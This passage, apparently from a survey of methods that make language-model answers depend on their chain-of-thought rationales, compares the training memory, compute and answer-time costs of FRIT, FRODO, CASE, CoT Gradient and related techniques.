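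Repair may take longer for Qwen because fewer of its steps pass the importance test. If new steps pass at the rates measured on GSM8K before training, FRIT would need about 3 attempts per step for Qwen and 1.6 for Mistral. It would then use the most compute on the models whose answers depend least on their rationales, which are the ones that need it. Swaroop and colleagues have published their pairs, so others can repeat the final training with little compute, but the pairs suit only the models that produced them. Each evaluation run took a further 2 to 5 hours on one GPU.

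FRODO needs counterfactual rationales from a large model, which Paul and colleagues say can be expensive. It then trains one model in two stages to write the reasoning and a separate model to answer. CASE trains a single model, but that model has to process all four versions of each example in full, so one pass through the data takes almost four times as much computation as ordinary SFT.

The update mask and gradient mask of Jia and colleagues need a lot of memory when rationales are long. Standard software computes attention without storing the full table of scores between every pair of tokens, but these two masks require that table. The table has s² · n · L entries for s tokens, n attention heads and L layers. For a model with 28 heads and 28 layers, at two bytes per entry, a text of 1,000 tokens needs 1.6 GB and a text of 8,000 tokens needs 100 GB. Mathematical reasoning easily reaches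 such lengths, so the researchers could not use either mask on DAPO-Math.

CoT Gradient avoids the table. It runs each linear layer twice during the update, once for the rationale tokens and once, with the weights frozen, for the rest. FACT adds a partial pass through the network to find the disturbance it applies to the question. For both methods, the additional compute grows in proportion to the length of the text.

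### Computing costs at answer time

Any added time per answer recurs for as long as the model is in use. Wang and colleagues timed Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy with one A100 GPU. The untuned model took 3.14 seconds per question, FoCus 3.45, CASE 4.55, DUᶜ 4.79 and FRODO 13.71. Wang and colleagues attribute CASE's slowdown to its attention mask, but DUᶜ has no mask and took longer than CASE, so longer rationales after fine-tuning may explain much of the slowdown. CASE avoids the quadratic overhead of the update mask because it hides the question only from the few answer tokens.

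FRODO takes 4.4 times as long as the untuned model. Two eight-billion-parameter models also need about 32 GB of memory at 16-bit precision, twice as much as one. Having two models doesn't fully explain the extra time, because the answering model only reads a finished rationale and writes a short answer. A better implementation could probably reduce the difference. CSR, FRIT and CoT Gradient each produce a single model that runs in the ordinary way, so the trained model needs more compute per question only if its rationales get longer. With FRIT, their length hardly changed.
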